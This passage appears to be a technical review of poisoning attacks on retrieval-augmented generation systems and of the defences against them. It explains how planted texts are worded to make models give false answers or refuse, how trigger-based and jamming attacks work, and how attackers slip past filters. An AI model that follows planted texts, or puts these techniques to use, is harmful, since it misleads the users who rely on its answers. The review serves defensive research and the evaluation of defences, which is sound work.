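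These results are compatible, because an attacker whose single text ranks fourth needs k to be at least 4, while an attacker who holds the top five places can only be hurt by the retrieval of a sixth text. A defender doesn't know which kind of attacker to expect, so changing k is a poor defence by itself. Whether the extra texts help also depends on what they contain.

### Collections with more than one true text

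*Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 attacks on five question sets, using a RAG system built with GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model. The researchers then enlarged each collection in two stages by adding more texts that contained the correct answers. The table shows the success rate of black-box PoisonedRAG.

| Question set | Original collection | More true texts | Many more true texts |
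|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 62% | 11% | 3% |
| HotpotQA | 81% | 20% | 5% |
| MS-MARCO | 81% | 30% | 8% |
| BoolQ | 65% | 35% | 11% |
| SQuAD | 91% | 21% | 4% |

Even on the original Natural Questions collection, PoisonedRAG succeeded on 62% of questions, far below the 97% in the first paper. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap to the different language model. Planted instructions, which had done worse than PoisonedRAG in 2024, now did better, succeeding on 94% of the same questions.

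The drop from left to right has two causes. In the original Natural Questions collection, the retriever usually found only one text with the correct answer, so it had few true texts to rank above the planted ones. In the enlarged collections, true texts displaced many of the planted texts and gave the model good reason to reject those that remained. With the largest collection for Natural Questions, planted texts filled about a fifth of the context and the attack succeeded 3% of the time. Zou and colleagues got 48% with the same share, although on a different model. The shortage of true texts in the original collection also explains why Zhang and colleagues found that most attacks on it worked at every k they tried, since retrieving more texts mostly brought in irrelevant ones.

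Pereira and colleagues found that adding a second, clean copy of the same collection helped much less, lowering the attack's success rate by about 4 percentage points. Poisoning the second copy as well raised the rate by about 6 points. A duplicate adds only one more copy of each true text, which may be too little to crowd out the planted one.

So PoisonedRAG's headline figure applies best to questions that few documents answer. Thousands of web pages say who wrote a famous play, and an attacker would have to outrank many of them, but the opening date of a minor lighthouse or a small company's refund policy may appear in only one document. Attackers may also interfere with each other. *Needle-in-RAG* (2026) refers to recent benchmark studies arguing that success rates measured with one attacker are misleading when several compete to plant different answers.

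### What the attacker has to know in advance

PoisonedRAG needs the target question, and the black-box version copies it word for word into the planted texts, but real users phrase questions in their own way. Zou and colleagues planted the texts and then had GPT-4 reword each question five times. The black-box success rate fell from 97% to 87% on Natural Questions and from 91% to 79% on MS-MARCO.

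*Confundo* (2026) reports a much larger loss. It compares a new attack with four earlier ones, including PoisonedRAG, and finds that the earlier ones already do poorly with the exact wording and lose a further 40–50% when users paraphrase. The size of the loss is uncertain because the comparison comes from researchers promoting a rival method, and the main question set is about Harry Potter rather than general knowledge. But a chatbot may reword questions even when users don't. Zhang and colleagues tested a system that rewrites each question based on the conversation so far, and found that the attacks became less effective.

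Later attacks need less advance knowledge. Xu and colleagues describe UniC-RAG, in which the attacker groups many different questions and writes a few texts to target them all. This combines Zhong and colleagues' idea of grouping questions with the requirement that the text also change the answer. In *MIRAGE* (2025), the attacker knows neither the users' questions nor their topics, and prepares a document using invented questions. The researchers then test the document on real questions that were not used to prepare it.

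Attackers may also not know what kind of retriever they face, and the two older attacks differ in how well they work against BM25. This traditional search method scores a text by the words it shares with the question and gives rare words more weight. The passages of Zhong and colleagues never reached BM25's top 20, even when the researchers tuned them for it, because the questions in a group share only common words like "what". Pereira and colleagues, whose planted texts repeat the key words of one particular question, found BM25 the most vulnerable of three retrievers. Their success rate was about 7 percentage points lower against a retriever based on embeddings and about 14 points lower against one that follows links between related documents. A company that chose BM25 because of Zhong and colleagues' 2023 results would therefore be more exposed to the 2024 attack of Pereira and colleagues.

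### Getting the texts into the collection

In these experiments the researchers added the poisoned texts to their own copies of a collection. *ToxicRAG* (2026) reports that none of its poisoned documents went to a public search engine, a commercial RAG service or a knowledge base in actual use. This is responsible, but the success rates therefore apply only after an attacker has managed to get texts into a real collection, which is the hardest step in practice.

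The figures from Zou and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how much this matters. Suppose an attacker submits five texts, each has an independent 50% chance of surviving until the system copies the source, and the retriever fetches every survivor. Weighting the Natural Questions column of the earlier table by the probability of each number of survivors gives an overall success rate of about 75%. If each text has only a 20% chance, the rate is still about 40%. Moderation that removes most of the planted texts therefore leaves a serious threat. Both rates are probably too high, however, because a moderator who finds one suspicious edit is likely to check the same person's others.

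Splitting documents into pieces could also make the attack harder. In the Wikipedia test, the researchers cut the genuine articles into pieces of 100 words, but each planted text was a separate entry. A sentence inserted into a real article would probably share its piece with some of the article's own words, which could lower its score or supply the correct answer. An attacker who controls a whole web page avoids this problem. So does an employee who can upload files to a company's collection, though the employee's name would be in the records.

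### Models that trust their context less

PoisonedRAG also depends on the model treating the retrieved texts as true. Zou and colleagues encouraged this with standing instructions to answer from those texts and to say "I don't know" if the answer wasn't there. Even so, the models sometimes didn't give the attacker's answer. For example, one planted text claimed that the acetate ion had a new name but mentioned the old one in passing, and GPT-3.5 gave the correct name.

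Newer models differ widely in how vulnerable they are to these attacks. Zhang and colleagues ran the attacks on ten recent models in 2025 and found all of them vulnerable, though Claude was markedly more resistant than the rest. Pereira and colleagues compared two open models from 2025 and found that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b gave the planted answer about 17 percentage points more often than Meta's Llama 4 Scout, and declined to answer about 8 points less often. A model that is more willing to answer looks more helpful in ordinary use, so a company that compares models only on questions without poisoned documents could easily pick the more vulnerable one.

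*DenialRAG* (2026) tests five attacks on four cheaper models and four of the most capable ones. All five do worse on the capable models, though by very different amounts. The paper's own attack, which uses one document, succeeded in 52.3% of cases on GPT-4o, 69.3% on GPT-5.2 and 39.7% on GPT-5.5, so newer models were not consistently more resistant. The paper suggests that attacks generally do worse on stronger models because these models compare a retrieved claim with what they learned in training. An attack that presented its false claim as more recent information lost less of its effect, presumably because training data can't rule out a later change.

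That explanation implies that the public question sets, which mostly ask about well-known facts, make capable models look safer than they are in many real uses. A model learns little or nothing in training about new events and internal records, so it has little or nothing to compare with a planted text on those subjects.

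## Retrieval attacks that use one document, a trigger or a refusal

PoisonedRAG works best when the attacker plants about five texts per question and knows each question in advance. Later attacks relax one of these requirements or pursue a different aim. CorruptRAG and DenialRAG change the answer to a known question with a single text. Phantom, BadRAG and AgentPoison affect any question that contains a chosen word or phrase. Jamming attacks make the system refuse to answer. Xu and colleagues classify a false answer as a violation of the system's integrity and a refusal as a violation of its availability. An attacker can pursue either aim on known questions or future ones.

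### Presenting the true answer as outdated

*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced CorruptRAG, an attack in which the attacker can add only one text to the collection per question. The attacker can't read the collection or inspect the retriever or the language model, but knows the correct answer, which any user can get by asking the system.

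The planted text opens with the question, as in PoisonedRAG, then describes the true answer as outdated and the attacker's answer as the latest finding. The simpler version, CorruptRAG-AS, fills in a fixed template. In CorruptRAG-AK, a language model rewrites the template as a passage of about 30 words that reads like reference text. If a model reading the passage doesn't give the false answer, the first model tries again. The rewritten passage should also affect related questions, which the template usually doesn't.

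The researchers tested four models from before 2025, including GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o, and attacked 100 questions from each of the three sets that Zou and colleagues had used. CorruptRAG-AS succeeded on 84–98% of questions and CorruptRAG-AK on 85–97%. PoisonedRAG, limited to one text, succeeded on 52–83%.

A single poisoned text can determine the model's answer partly because few of the other retrieved texts contain the correct one, but its wording matters too. Suppose three texts say that the imaginary lighthouse opened in 1913 and one says 1931. A reader who considers only these two years, and treats each text as independent and right nine times out of ten, should favor 1913 by 81 to 1. If the fourth text persuades the reader that the other three copied the same old guidebook, those three count as one text and the odds are even. If it also mentions newer records, the reader should favor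 1931. Language models don't necessarily weigh evidence this way, but the reasoning would be sound if the claim about the guidebook were true. The true texts don't rebut that claim because their writers never saw it.

The experiments fit this explanation. When Zhang and colleagues used a defence that expands the context with correct knowledge, the success rate of one-text PoisonedRAG on Natural Questions fell from 69% to 14%. The rate for CorruptRAG-AS fell only from 97% to 80%, and for CorruptRAG-AK from 95% to 81%. Retrieving 30 texts instead of five made little difference to either version of CorruptRAG.

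### Denying what the model already knows

*DenialRAG*, from August 2026, describes an attack with the same access and the same limit of one text, of up to 100 words. The text calls the correct answer a mistake and explains why earlier sources made it, whereas CorruptRAG's text concedes that the answer used to be accepted. This explanation is new, but naming the correct answer is not, because CorruptRAG-AS had already done so. The paper presents naming it as a departure from earlier attacks, which it says avoided doing so in order not to remind the model of what it had learned in training.

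To find out which parts of the passage make the attack succeed, the researchers removed or changed one element at a time and tested each version on four models. Removing the denial lowered the average success rate across the three question sets by 17.1 percentage points. A one-sentence denial preserved most of the effect on two of the sets. Keeping the style of a correction but leaving out the true answer lowered the success rate by about 7 to 12 points, perhaps because the model then has nothing to connect the denial to. The attack also succeeded less often when the denial came last.

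In another test on Natural Questions, the researchers made sure that the planted text was in the context and varied the number of clean texts beside it. With no clean texts, the attack succeeded on 87% of questions for Mistral-7B and 86% for LLaMA-3.1-8B. With 19 clean texts, it succeeded on 93% for Mistral-7B and 83% for LLaMA-3.1-8B. Both are small models from 2024. The table compares the attack with CorruptRAG-AK on a wider range of models, giving success rates for Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS-MARCO in that order.

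| Model | CorruptRAG-AK | DenialRAG |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 77 / 85 / 70% | 89 / 94 / 86% |
| GPT-4o | 44 / 57 / 36% | 55 / 61 / 41% |
| GPT-5.2 | 82 / 91 / 80% | 69 / 77 / 62% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76 / 91 / 69% | 44 / 44 / 31% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 60 / 49 / 46% | 60 / 49 / 48% |

Claiming that the answer has changed works far better on GPT-5.5 than claiming that it was always wrong. The absolute figures are less certain than this comparison. The CorruptRAG paper reports 85–89% for CorruptRAG-AK on GPT-4o, roughly twice the rates in the table. *DenialRAG* used only questions that the system answered correctly without an attack, which removes some easy targets but may not explain the whole gap. It also counted any reply that contained the false answer as a success, even if the reply rejected that answer.

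### Texts that wait for a trigger

Phantom, BadRAG and AgentPoison all date from 2024. Their attackers don't know the questions in advance, but they do need white-box access to the retriever. In Phantom and BadRAG, the attacker picks a trigger that ordinary users might include in a question, then adjusts the planted text P until the retriever scores it highly for questions with the trigger and poorly for all others. In simplified form, Phantom maximises

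(average Sim(Q, P) for questions with the trigger) − (average Sim(Q, P) for other questions)

BadRAG has the same goal and uses a contrastive loss, a formula that rewards higher scores for triggered questions than for other questions. The planted text also contains a payload that sets off the model's safety training, so the model refuses a harmless question.

The result resembles a backdoor, but no one has trained the model to respond to the trigger. The retriever matches the trigger to the text, and the model processes the text as it would any other retrieved text. Deleting the text therefore removes the effect completely.

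AgentPoison reverses the procedure. The attacker computes a trigger string that moves any question containing it into a distinctive region of the retriever's embedding space, and places the planted text there. The retriever then returns that text very reliably when the trigger is present, but no user would type the string by accident, so the attacker must either ask the question themselves or insert the string into someone else's question.

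This complicates the most direct comparison of the three attacks, a benchmark of 13 attacks and seven defences that Zhang and colleagues published in May 2025. They excluded another attack because it requires changing the user's question, yet they tested AgentPoison on questions that contained its trigger string. In the benchmark, all three attacks had to make GPT-4o-mini refuse to answer, although Phantom can also steer a model towards biased or harmful output, and AgentPoison can make an agent call a particular tool.

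On Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS-MARCO, AgentPoison succeeded on 99–100% of questions. BadRAG succeeded on 35%, 30% and 6%, and Phantom failed on all three datasets. The main reason for the gap seems to be that the retriever used cosine similarity, which ignores the length of an embedding. The dot product rises with length as well as with closeness of direction, so an attacker can gain by making a planted text's embedding longer. For example, if a question's embedding has length 1, a planted text with length 3 and cosine similarity 0.5 has a dot product of 1.5. It outranks a clean text with length 1 and cosine similarity 0.9, whose dot product is only 0.9. When the retriever used the dot product instead, BadRAG's success rate rose to 72–81% and Phantom's to 97%.

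Some refusals were not caused by the planted texts. With a different retriever, ANCE, the system refused 35% of the questions containing BadRAG's or Phantom's trigger, although ANCE retrieved almost none of the planted texts. An odd word in the question apparently confused the system on its own. An experiment on triggered refusals should therefore also measure how often the system refuses the same questions when the collection contains no planted texts.

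### Making the system decline to answer

The jamming attacks that Zhang and colleagues tested in 2024 target questions the attacker knows in advance and need no access to the retriever's internals. Each planted text begins with the question, and the three attacks differ in how they write the rest. JamInject adds an instruction to refuse, which makes it a prompt injection. JamOracle uses a language model to write a passage that leads a reader to conclude that the question has no available answer. JamOpt repeatedly changes the wording to bring the system's reply closer to a chosen refusal, so the attacker must be able to see the replies.

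On the five original question sets, JamInject succeeded on 68–100% of questions and JamOracle on 62–99%. JamOpt, which takes the most effort, did worst, at 35–80%. Jamming is also hard for a user to recognise as an attack, because a well-behaved system should reply "I don't know" when its collection lacks the answer.

### Which results hold up in harder tests

The table gives the benchmark's success rates on Natural Questions with GPT-4o-mini. For the middle columns, the researchers added five or 30 correct texts per question to the collection. FLARE is a retrieval design that searches the collection only when the model seems unsure of its answer. In the last column, the question comes at the end of a conversation.

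| Attack | Original collection | 5 true texts added | 30 true texts added | FLARE, original collection | Conversation, original collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG (black-box) | 62% | 11% | 3% | 11% | 44% |
| CorruptRAG-AS | 89% | 14% | 0% | 4% | 34% |
| CorruptRAG-AK | 88% | 50% | 20% | 12% | 48% |
| JamInject | 85% | 3% | 2% | 2% | 47% |
| JamOracle | 87% | 5% | 4% | 5% | 21% |
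| AgentPoison | 99% | 5% | 3% | 1% | 30% |
| BadRAG | 35% | 1% | 1% | 3% | 20% |
| Phantom | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 20% |

The CorruptRAG rows are not results for a single text. The benchmark also reports an F1-score, which combines the share of retrieved texts that are planted (precision) with the share of planted texts that the system retrieves (recall):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

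If only one of the five retrieved texts is planted, precision is at most 0.2 and recall at most 1, so F1 can't exceed 0.33. The benchmark lists F1 scores of 0.86 for CorruptRAG-AS and 0.95 for CorruptRAG-AK on the original collection, so the researchers must have planted several texts per question, probably five.

CorruptRAG-AK is the most resilient attack when there are many true texts. With five true texts added, its texts made up about 40% of the context and the attack succeeded on half of the questions. PoisonedRAG's texts made up about 48% of the context, but that attack succeeded on only 11%. The wording of the malicious texts thus mattered more than their number, as the lighthouse example would suggest. Baolei Zhang is the first author of both the CorruptRAG paper and the benchmark, which might have biased the test in CorruptRAG's favor, but the independent results on GPT-5.5 support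 the same conclusion. The benchmark's introduction attributes this resilience to CorruptRAG-AS, but its figures contradict that.

Refusals, by contrast, nearly disappear when true texts are added. With five added, JamOracle's texts still filled about a quarter of the context but stopped only 5% of answers. This is probably because a model can give a false answer despite the true texts, but there is no reason to reply "I don't know" when several texts in the context contain an answer.

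The test probably overstates how much a well-stocked collection protects against attack. GPT-4o-mini wrote the added texts to support the correct answer, and each began with the target question, a method attackers also use to get a text retrieved. Real articles rarely open with a user's exact question. A company's page of frequently asked questions is more like the added texts, but only for the questions the company has foreseen.

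Most of the six advanced retrieval designs in the benchmark gave little protection on the original collection. CorruptRAG-AK succeeded on 63% to 89% of questions in five of them. FLARE did much better because it often skips the collection, but it can also miss correct information there. In the tests with 30 true texts added, FLARE answered 76% of questions correctly under the CorruptRAG-AS attack, while the ordinary system, which read the true texts, answered 97%. FLARE would presumably lose its advantage on questions about a company's internal records, because it would have to retrieve them.

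In the conversations, the system rewrote the user's last question, which weakened the attacks that plant false answers but didn't stop them. CorruptRAG-AK still succeeded on 32–53% of questions across seven models. The refusal figures are unreliable. AgentPoison, BadRAG and Phantom seem to succeed on 20–30% of questions with GPT-4o-mini and on about 70% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the retriever fetched essentially none of their texts, so the system was refusing for other reasons. Those reasons may also account for many of the refusals in the JamInject and JamOracle rows.

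The attacks remained strong on a multimodal system, which retrieves pairs of images and texts. JamInject succeeded on 95–100% of 50 questions across six models, and CorruptRAG-AK on 83–98%. But the attacker attached the same image that the user would submit, which almost guarantees retrieval. This is realistic for a famous building but much less so for a photograph the user has just taken.

The researchers also tested agents on 100 commonsense questions, with a memory of 10,000 entries. AgentPoison's success rate ranged from 4% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 83% on GPT-4o, and CorruptRAG-AK's from 51% to 94% across seven models. The attacker again had help, because it could set both the embedding that the retriever searches and the text that the model reads. For CorruptRAG-AK, it used the target question's own embedding. Someone who can only submit text to an agent couldn't choose the embedding.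 The questions also have yes-or-no answers, so an agent that makes an ordinary mistake gives the attacker's answer by accident.

All the models in the benchmark date from early 2025 or before. Newer models may weaken some attacks, but attackers can use them too. When GPT-4.1 rather than GPT-4o-mini wrote the passages for PoisonedRAG, the success rate against the same system rose from 62% to 84%. The researchers estimated that attacking all 100 questions with GPT-4.1 would cost about $96.

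### An honest correction and a poisoned one

Suppose a local historian learns from the lighthouse's logbook that it opened in 1931. She writes a short note that gives the new year, explains that 1913 came from a guidebook that swapped two digits, and cites the logbook. An attacker who wants the system to say 1931 when the true year is 1913 would write much the same note. Both texts contradict the rest of the collection, name the old answer and explain the error. *DenialRAG* includes a step that discards any generated passage that doesn't read like a correction.

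A language model that inspects the text has little evidence of an attack to detect. Zhang and colleagues tested such a detector, originally designed for prompt injections, on Natural Questions. It caught 95% of texts that contained an explicit instruction but only 10% of CorruptRAG's texts, and it wrongly flagged 20% of clean texts. In the CorruptRAG test, a flagged text was therefore less likely to be poisoned than one picked at random. Clean encyclopedia texts are also easier to distinguish from poisoned texts than honest corrections would be, so a fair test of any such detector should include both honest and poisoned corrections.

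Comparing the note with what the model learned in training doesn't show whether it is an attack or an honest correction either. A model that rejects every contradiction will reject the historian's correction along with the attacker's text. Counting the texts on each side favors the old answer in both cases, since an honest correction is usually outnumbered when it first appears.

The difference lies outside the text, so someone would have to check whether the logbook exists and gives that year, whether the note comes from the museum that keeps it, and who added the note to the collection. These checks are practical for a few important facts, such as drug doses or refund terms, but hardly for every sentence in a collection of millions. Until they are done, the system could report both years and state that its sources conflict, which would leave the user less certain but not misled.

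## Defences against poisoned retrieval and the quality of their tests

Checking who wrote a text is the surest way to tell a poisoned correction from an honest one, but few published defences do it. Most examine the retrieved texts or change how the model uses them, and their designers usually report that attacks almost stop working. Two preprints from October 2026 give reasons to doubt many of these reports. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, 2026) examines the poisoned texts used to test defences, and *Prevented is Not Protected* (Dahal and Xiong, 2026) counts the errors that a defence adds.

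### Filtering the retrieved texts

A filter scores each retrieved text and removes the suspicious ones before the model reads them. One possible score is perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is to a language model. It exposes the jumbled passages of Zhong and colleagues, but PoisonedRAG's passages read normally. In *TrustRAG*, Zhou, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that the perplexities of clean and poisoned texts overlapped considerably. Kumar and Sahaym set a perplexity limit that about 1% of clean texts should exceed, and the filter missed all of PoisonedRAG's passages for Natural Questions.

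TrustRAG, a defence by Zhou and colleagues, looks for retrieved texts that resemble each other. An attacker who plants five passages about one question usually generates them all in the same way, so their embeddings lie close together. TrustRAG sorts the retrieved texts into two groups by embedding and removes a group whose members are suspiciously alike. It also checks how many words the texts share in the same order. A planted text and a clean one share few, so this check keeps TrustRAG from removing clean texts grouped with a single planted one.

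The filter is weak against a single planted text, because there is no similar text to group it with. Zhou and colleagues tested it on Natural Questions with Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024. When one of the five retrieved texts was planted, the attack succeeded on 73% of questions without a defence and on 50% with the filter. With two to five planted texts, the filter lowered the success rate from 93–98% to 2–19%.

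TrustRAG therefore has a second stage, in which the model generates information about the question without using any documents, compares it with the remaining texts, and discards information that conflicts or seems irrelevant. The model then selects either its own information or the texts as the basis for its answer. With both stages, the attack succeeded on 9% of questions when one text was planted and on 1–2% when more were planted.

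These results depend partly on the questions. Llama answered 70% of the Natural Questions items correctly without any documents, so it often had a true answer to compare with the planted one. On HotpotQA, where that figure was only 38%, one planted text still succeeded 18% of the time. This stage would probably help even less with a company's internal records.

*SeCon-RAG* (2025) applies the clustering idea to the whole collection before retrieval and excludes texts that lie too close to the centre of their cluster. Legitimate near-duplicates, such as successive editions of a manual, may also lie close together. Kumar and Sahaym class FilterRAG as a supervised filter, which learns from labelled examples of clean and malicious texts. A supervised filter may fail on an attack that doesn't resemble its examples.

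### Answering from each text separately

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes RobustRAG, which has the model answer the question several times, each time from a single retrieved text or a small group of texts, and then combines the answers. It doesn't try to recognise poisoned texts. A planted text may claim that all the other sources copied an old guidebook, but this claim can affect only the answer based on that text.

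If the possible answers are fixed, the system can count the votes for each. Suppose it retrieves five texts about the imaginary lighthouse that opened in 1913. Each planted text adds a vote for 1931 and replaces the lowest-ranked clean text in the top five. A clean text that doesn't mention the date adds no vote. The table shows the votes for 1913, then those for 1931.

| Planted texts | All five clean texts gave the year | Only the two highest-ranked did | Only the highest-ranked did |
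|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5–0 | 2–0 | 1–0 |
| 1 | 4–1 | 2–1 | 1–1 |
| 2 | 3–2 | 2–2 | 1–2 |
| 3 | 2–3 | 2–3 | 1–3 |

A well-documented fact survives two planted texts, while a fact that only one text mentions doesn't safely survive even one. In general, let A be the number of votes for the leading answer among the clean texts that remain, B the number for the runner-up and k′ the number of planted texts. The leading answer is certain to win if

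A − B > k′

because the attacker can add at most k′ votes to the runner-up. This is true whatever the planted texts contain, even if the attacker knows exactly how the defence works. Such a proof is called a certificate.

The certificate assumes a limit on how many of the retrieved texts are planted, which RobustRAG does not enforce. Xiang and colleagues consider a small number realistic for web search, where an attacker is unlikely to control most of the top results. But an attacker who plants five PoisonedRAG texts in a system that retrieves five may control every vote.

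Free-form answers are harder to count because the same answer can be worded differently, as in "1913" and "It opened in 1913". RobustRAG has two methods for them. The first extracts keywords from each answer and has the model answer again using only the most frequent ones. With ten answers and the settings for short questions, a keyword must occur in at least two answers, so one planted text can't add a keyword by itself. The second has the model read each text separately and adds up the probabilities it assigns to each possible next token. One text can add at most 1 to a token's total, so with the same settings the leading token is safe if its lead among the clean texts exceeds k′.

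The published tests of RobustRAG used ten retrieved texts, one of them planted, and models that are now old, mainly Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B. On Natural Questions, RobustRAG answered 53–62% of questions correctly without an attack. The researchers could certify a correct answer for 26–36% of those questions and for 69–71% of a set of multiple-choice questions. Questions without a certificate may still withstand real attacks, which can be weaker than the worst possible text that a certificate covers. In the short-answer tests, two published attacks succeeded on 37–97% of questions without a defence and on 3–15% with RobustRAG.

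No certificate was possible when five of the ten texts were planted. Zhou and colleagues tested RobustRAG for comparison with TrustRAG, and the attack's success rate against it on Natural Questions rose from 27% when one of five texts was planted to 83% when all five were.

### Reading activations and checking sources

RevPRAG trains a detector to distinguish the model's activations during poisoned answers from those during ordinary ones. The detector can therefore respond to a text's effect on the model even if the text looks normal. However, it needs access to the model's internals, which commercial services usually don't provide. It also acts only after the model has produced an answer, and someone still has to find the text responsible.

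Provenance means where a text came from and who added it. A system that uses provenance attaches a verified source to each text when it enters the collection and can then give more weight to sources with a good record. Kumar and Sahaym describe one version, in which the system blocks a text if its estimated probability of being poisoned is at least

1 / (1 + ρκ)

Here ρ is the harm of admitting a poisoned text divided by the harm of blocking a clean one. The factor κ depends on the source's record and ranges from 0.25 for a very good record to 20 for a very bad one, with 1 for a new source. With ρ = 5, the system blocks a new source's text when the probability that it is poisoned reaches 17%. The threshold is 44% for a source with a very good record and 1% for one with a very bad record. Because κ can't go below 0.25, even a source with a very good record can't get an obviously suspicious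 text through.

The experiments don't show how well this defence would work. Kumar and Sahaym claim no result for it because they invented the sources, and the source's name alone perfectly separated planted texts from clean ones. A real attacker could take over a trusted account or, like a dishonest employee, already have one. The system also needs people to settle which disputed texts were false, because otherwise it has no records to use.

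### How test texts give themselves away

PoisonedRAG's black-box texts all open with the exact target question, which few legitimate documents contain. A filter that only searched for the question would therefore look excellent in a test that used these texts.

Kumar and Sahaym examined 21 published evaluations to see how common this problem is. In 8 of them, they confirmed that the poisoned texts contained the question. These include the evaluations of TrustRAG and SeCon-RAG, and Zhang and colleagues' benchmark of 13 attacks. Another 5 used poisoned texts with a different giveaway, either unusual length or repetition. RobustRAG's evaluation, for example, repeated the poisoned passage five to ten times. In one case the poisoned texts had 119–162 words and the clean ones exactly 100, so counting words gave an AUROC of 0.999. Two evaluations had neither giveaway. For the remaining 6, including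 those of FilterRAG and RevPRAG, Kumar and Sahaym could not tell from the published material.

To measure how much the question matters, the researchers deleted it from the start of each of PoisonedRAG's texts for Natural Questions and changed nothing else. The retriever still fetched 93% of the texts for their target questions. The table shows how five filters did at the thresholds they would use in practice. RAGuard looks for texts whose two halves differ in perplexity or whose similarity to the question is unusual. RAGDefender, like TrustRAG, looks for groups of similar texts.

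| Filter | Poisoned texts missed, with the question | Poisoned texts missed, without it | Clean texts removed, with / without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for the exact question | 0% | 88.2% | 2.5% / 2.3% |
| RAGuard | 19.1% | 76.3% | 6.5% / 6.1% |
| RAGDefender | 4.5% | 17.2% | 2.5% / 11.7% |
| TrustRAG, filter only | 0% | 7.0% | 14.9% / 15.3% |
| Perplexity | 100% | 100% | 0.5% / 0.5% |

On the original texts, a simple search makes fewer errors of both kinds than RAGuard. RAGuard's AUROC also fell from 0.953 to 0.758 when the question was removed from the texts. Its good result on the original texts is therefore weak evidence of how it would handle a false statement that doesn't repeat the question.

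TrustRAG holds up much better when the question is removed from the planted texts, because it relies on their similarity to one another. This supports Zhou and colleagues' report that removing the question made little difference. Their paper says that they removed it in all their experiments, although Kumar and Sahaym found that the released code adds it. TrustRAG has a good detection rate, but its filter often leaves the model with no documents. When Kumar and Sahaym ran the released code on the original texts, planted texts filled all five retrieval places for 86 of 100 questions, and the filter removed every document for 84. This stops the false answer, but the model then has to answer from memory.

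### How a ranking can survive when the decision fails

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, whereas a filter in use compares each score with a fixed threshold. Suppose a filter removes every text that scores above 0.5. It scores three clean texts at 0.02, 0.05 and 0.10 and three poisoned ones at 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99, so it removes all the poisoned texts. An attacker then rewrites the poisoned texts so that they score 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40. They still rank above every clean text, so the AUROC is still 1, but the filter misses all three. A threshold of 0.15 would catch them, but the defender doesn't know that without seeing the new texts.

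Kumar and Sahaym got a similar result with their own filter, a small neural network, on questions about medical research. Their poisoned texts were much shorter than the clean ones, and the filter separated the two perfectly. When they padded the poisoned texts to normal length with shuffled words, the AUROC fell only to 0.953, but the share of poisoned texts that the filter missed rose from 0% to 98.6%. With a threshold that allowed 5% false positives, the filter would have missed 32.1%.

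The filter had learned to classify short texts as poisoned, so padding a text made it more likely to pass as clean. A version that ignored length missed only about 3% of the padded texts. Adjusting the threshold or the filter can fix this kind of failure. When the researchers also removed the question and padded the texts with ordinary prose, the AUROC fell to 0.503, which is chance level, so no threshold would have helped. But this also weakened the attack, because the retriever then fetched only 18% of the planted texts.

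The paper's title describes Kumar and Sahaym's own filter better than it describes RAGuard, whose ranking and decisions both got worse. The filter's failure wasn't inevitable, since a different kind of classifier given the same information caught all the padded texts. However, that classifier also failed once both giveaways were gone. Kumar and Sahaym don't recommend their filter, and an attacker who could observe which texts it admitted got 97.7% of poisoned texts past it.

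The experiments were also small, with 40 questions per collection, one retriever and collections of 21,000 to 34,000 texts. In a collection of millions, poisoned texts that omit the question would face more competition, so the retriever would fetch fewer than 93% of them. The researchers generated the poison from templates, except for the Natural Questions texts. They also wrote their own version of RAGuard, so its exact figures may not apply to the original. They report that in an earlier draft, a mistake in their version of another filter had made it block most clean texts. These limitations don't affect the survey of the 21 evaluations.

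### Fifty clean texts for each poisoned one

Poisoned texts are common in these tests but presumably rare in most real collections. If 1 in every 1,000 texts is poisoned, a filter with a 5% false-positive rate blocks about 50 clean texts for each poisoned one, even if it catches every poisoned text.

A filter that misses some poisoned texts blocks more clean texts for each poisoned one it catches. At a false-positive rate of 5%, RAGuard missed 21.6% of the original PoisonedRAG texts and 79.6% of those without the question. It would block about 64 clean texts for each poisoned one caught in the first case and about 245 in the second. In a typical test with five planted and five clean texts per question, a filter that has the same false-positive rate and catches every poisoned text blocks only one clean text for every 20 poisoned ones.

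Blocking a clean text does little harm when other retrieved texts contain the same information. But for many questions only one text has the answer, and a 5% false-positive rate would remove it for one such question in 20. To block no more than one clean text per poisoned text in this example, a filter would need a false-positive rate of about 0.1%. Measuring a rate that low takes thousands of clean texts, but Kumar and Sahaym set most of their thresholds using at most 200. In their survey, 12 of the 21 evaluations gave no false-positive rate at the threshold in use, so readers can't calculate how many clean texts would be blocked for each poisoned one.

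### Errors that a defence introduces

A defence can also cause false answers where there were none. Dahal and Xiong recorded four answers to each question, from the clean and the poisoned collection, with and without the defence. They then calculated the net benefit:

net reduction = attacks prevented − attacks introduced

In a test of 100 HotpotQA questions, each with one planted text in the collection, the attacker's answer appeared in 60 replies without a defence. With a version of TrustRAG, it disappeared from 20 of those replies but appeared in 20 others, so the total was still 60. Counting only the prevented attacks would make it look as if TrustRAG had reduced the total by a third.

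Counting every reply that contains the attacker's answer as a successful attack made TrustRAG look worse than it was. By that count, 40 replies changed, with 20 attacks prevented and 20 introduced. When the researchers read those replies, they confirmed 16 of the prevented attacks but only 6 of the introduced ones. In the other 14 replies counted as introduced attacks, the model mentioned the attacker's answer while questioning or rejecting it. The net reduction among the 40 replies was therefore 10 attacks, not zero. This way of counting is particularly misleading for a defence that leads the model to discuss conflicting sources.

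Dahal and Xiong also had GPT-4o-mini judge whether each reply endorsed the attacker's answer. The table shows how many of 100 replies it judged to have done so, with one planted text per question. RobustRAG here means a version of its keyword method, and the last column gives results for a simple instruction to be careful with unreliable evidence.

| Question set | No defence | RobustRAG | TrustRAG | Instruction to be careful |
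|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 35 | 34 | 11 | 61 |
| Natural Questions | 42 | 20 | 7 | 55 |

RobustRAG may help so little on HotpotQA because those questions require facts from more than one document, and a model that reads each text separately can't combine them. Xiang and colleagues had left such questions for future work. The instruction to be careful made results worse on both datasets, so a developer should test such an instruction before adding it.

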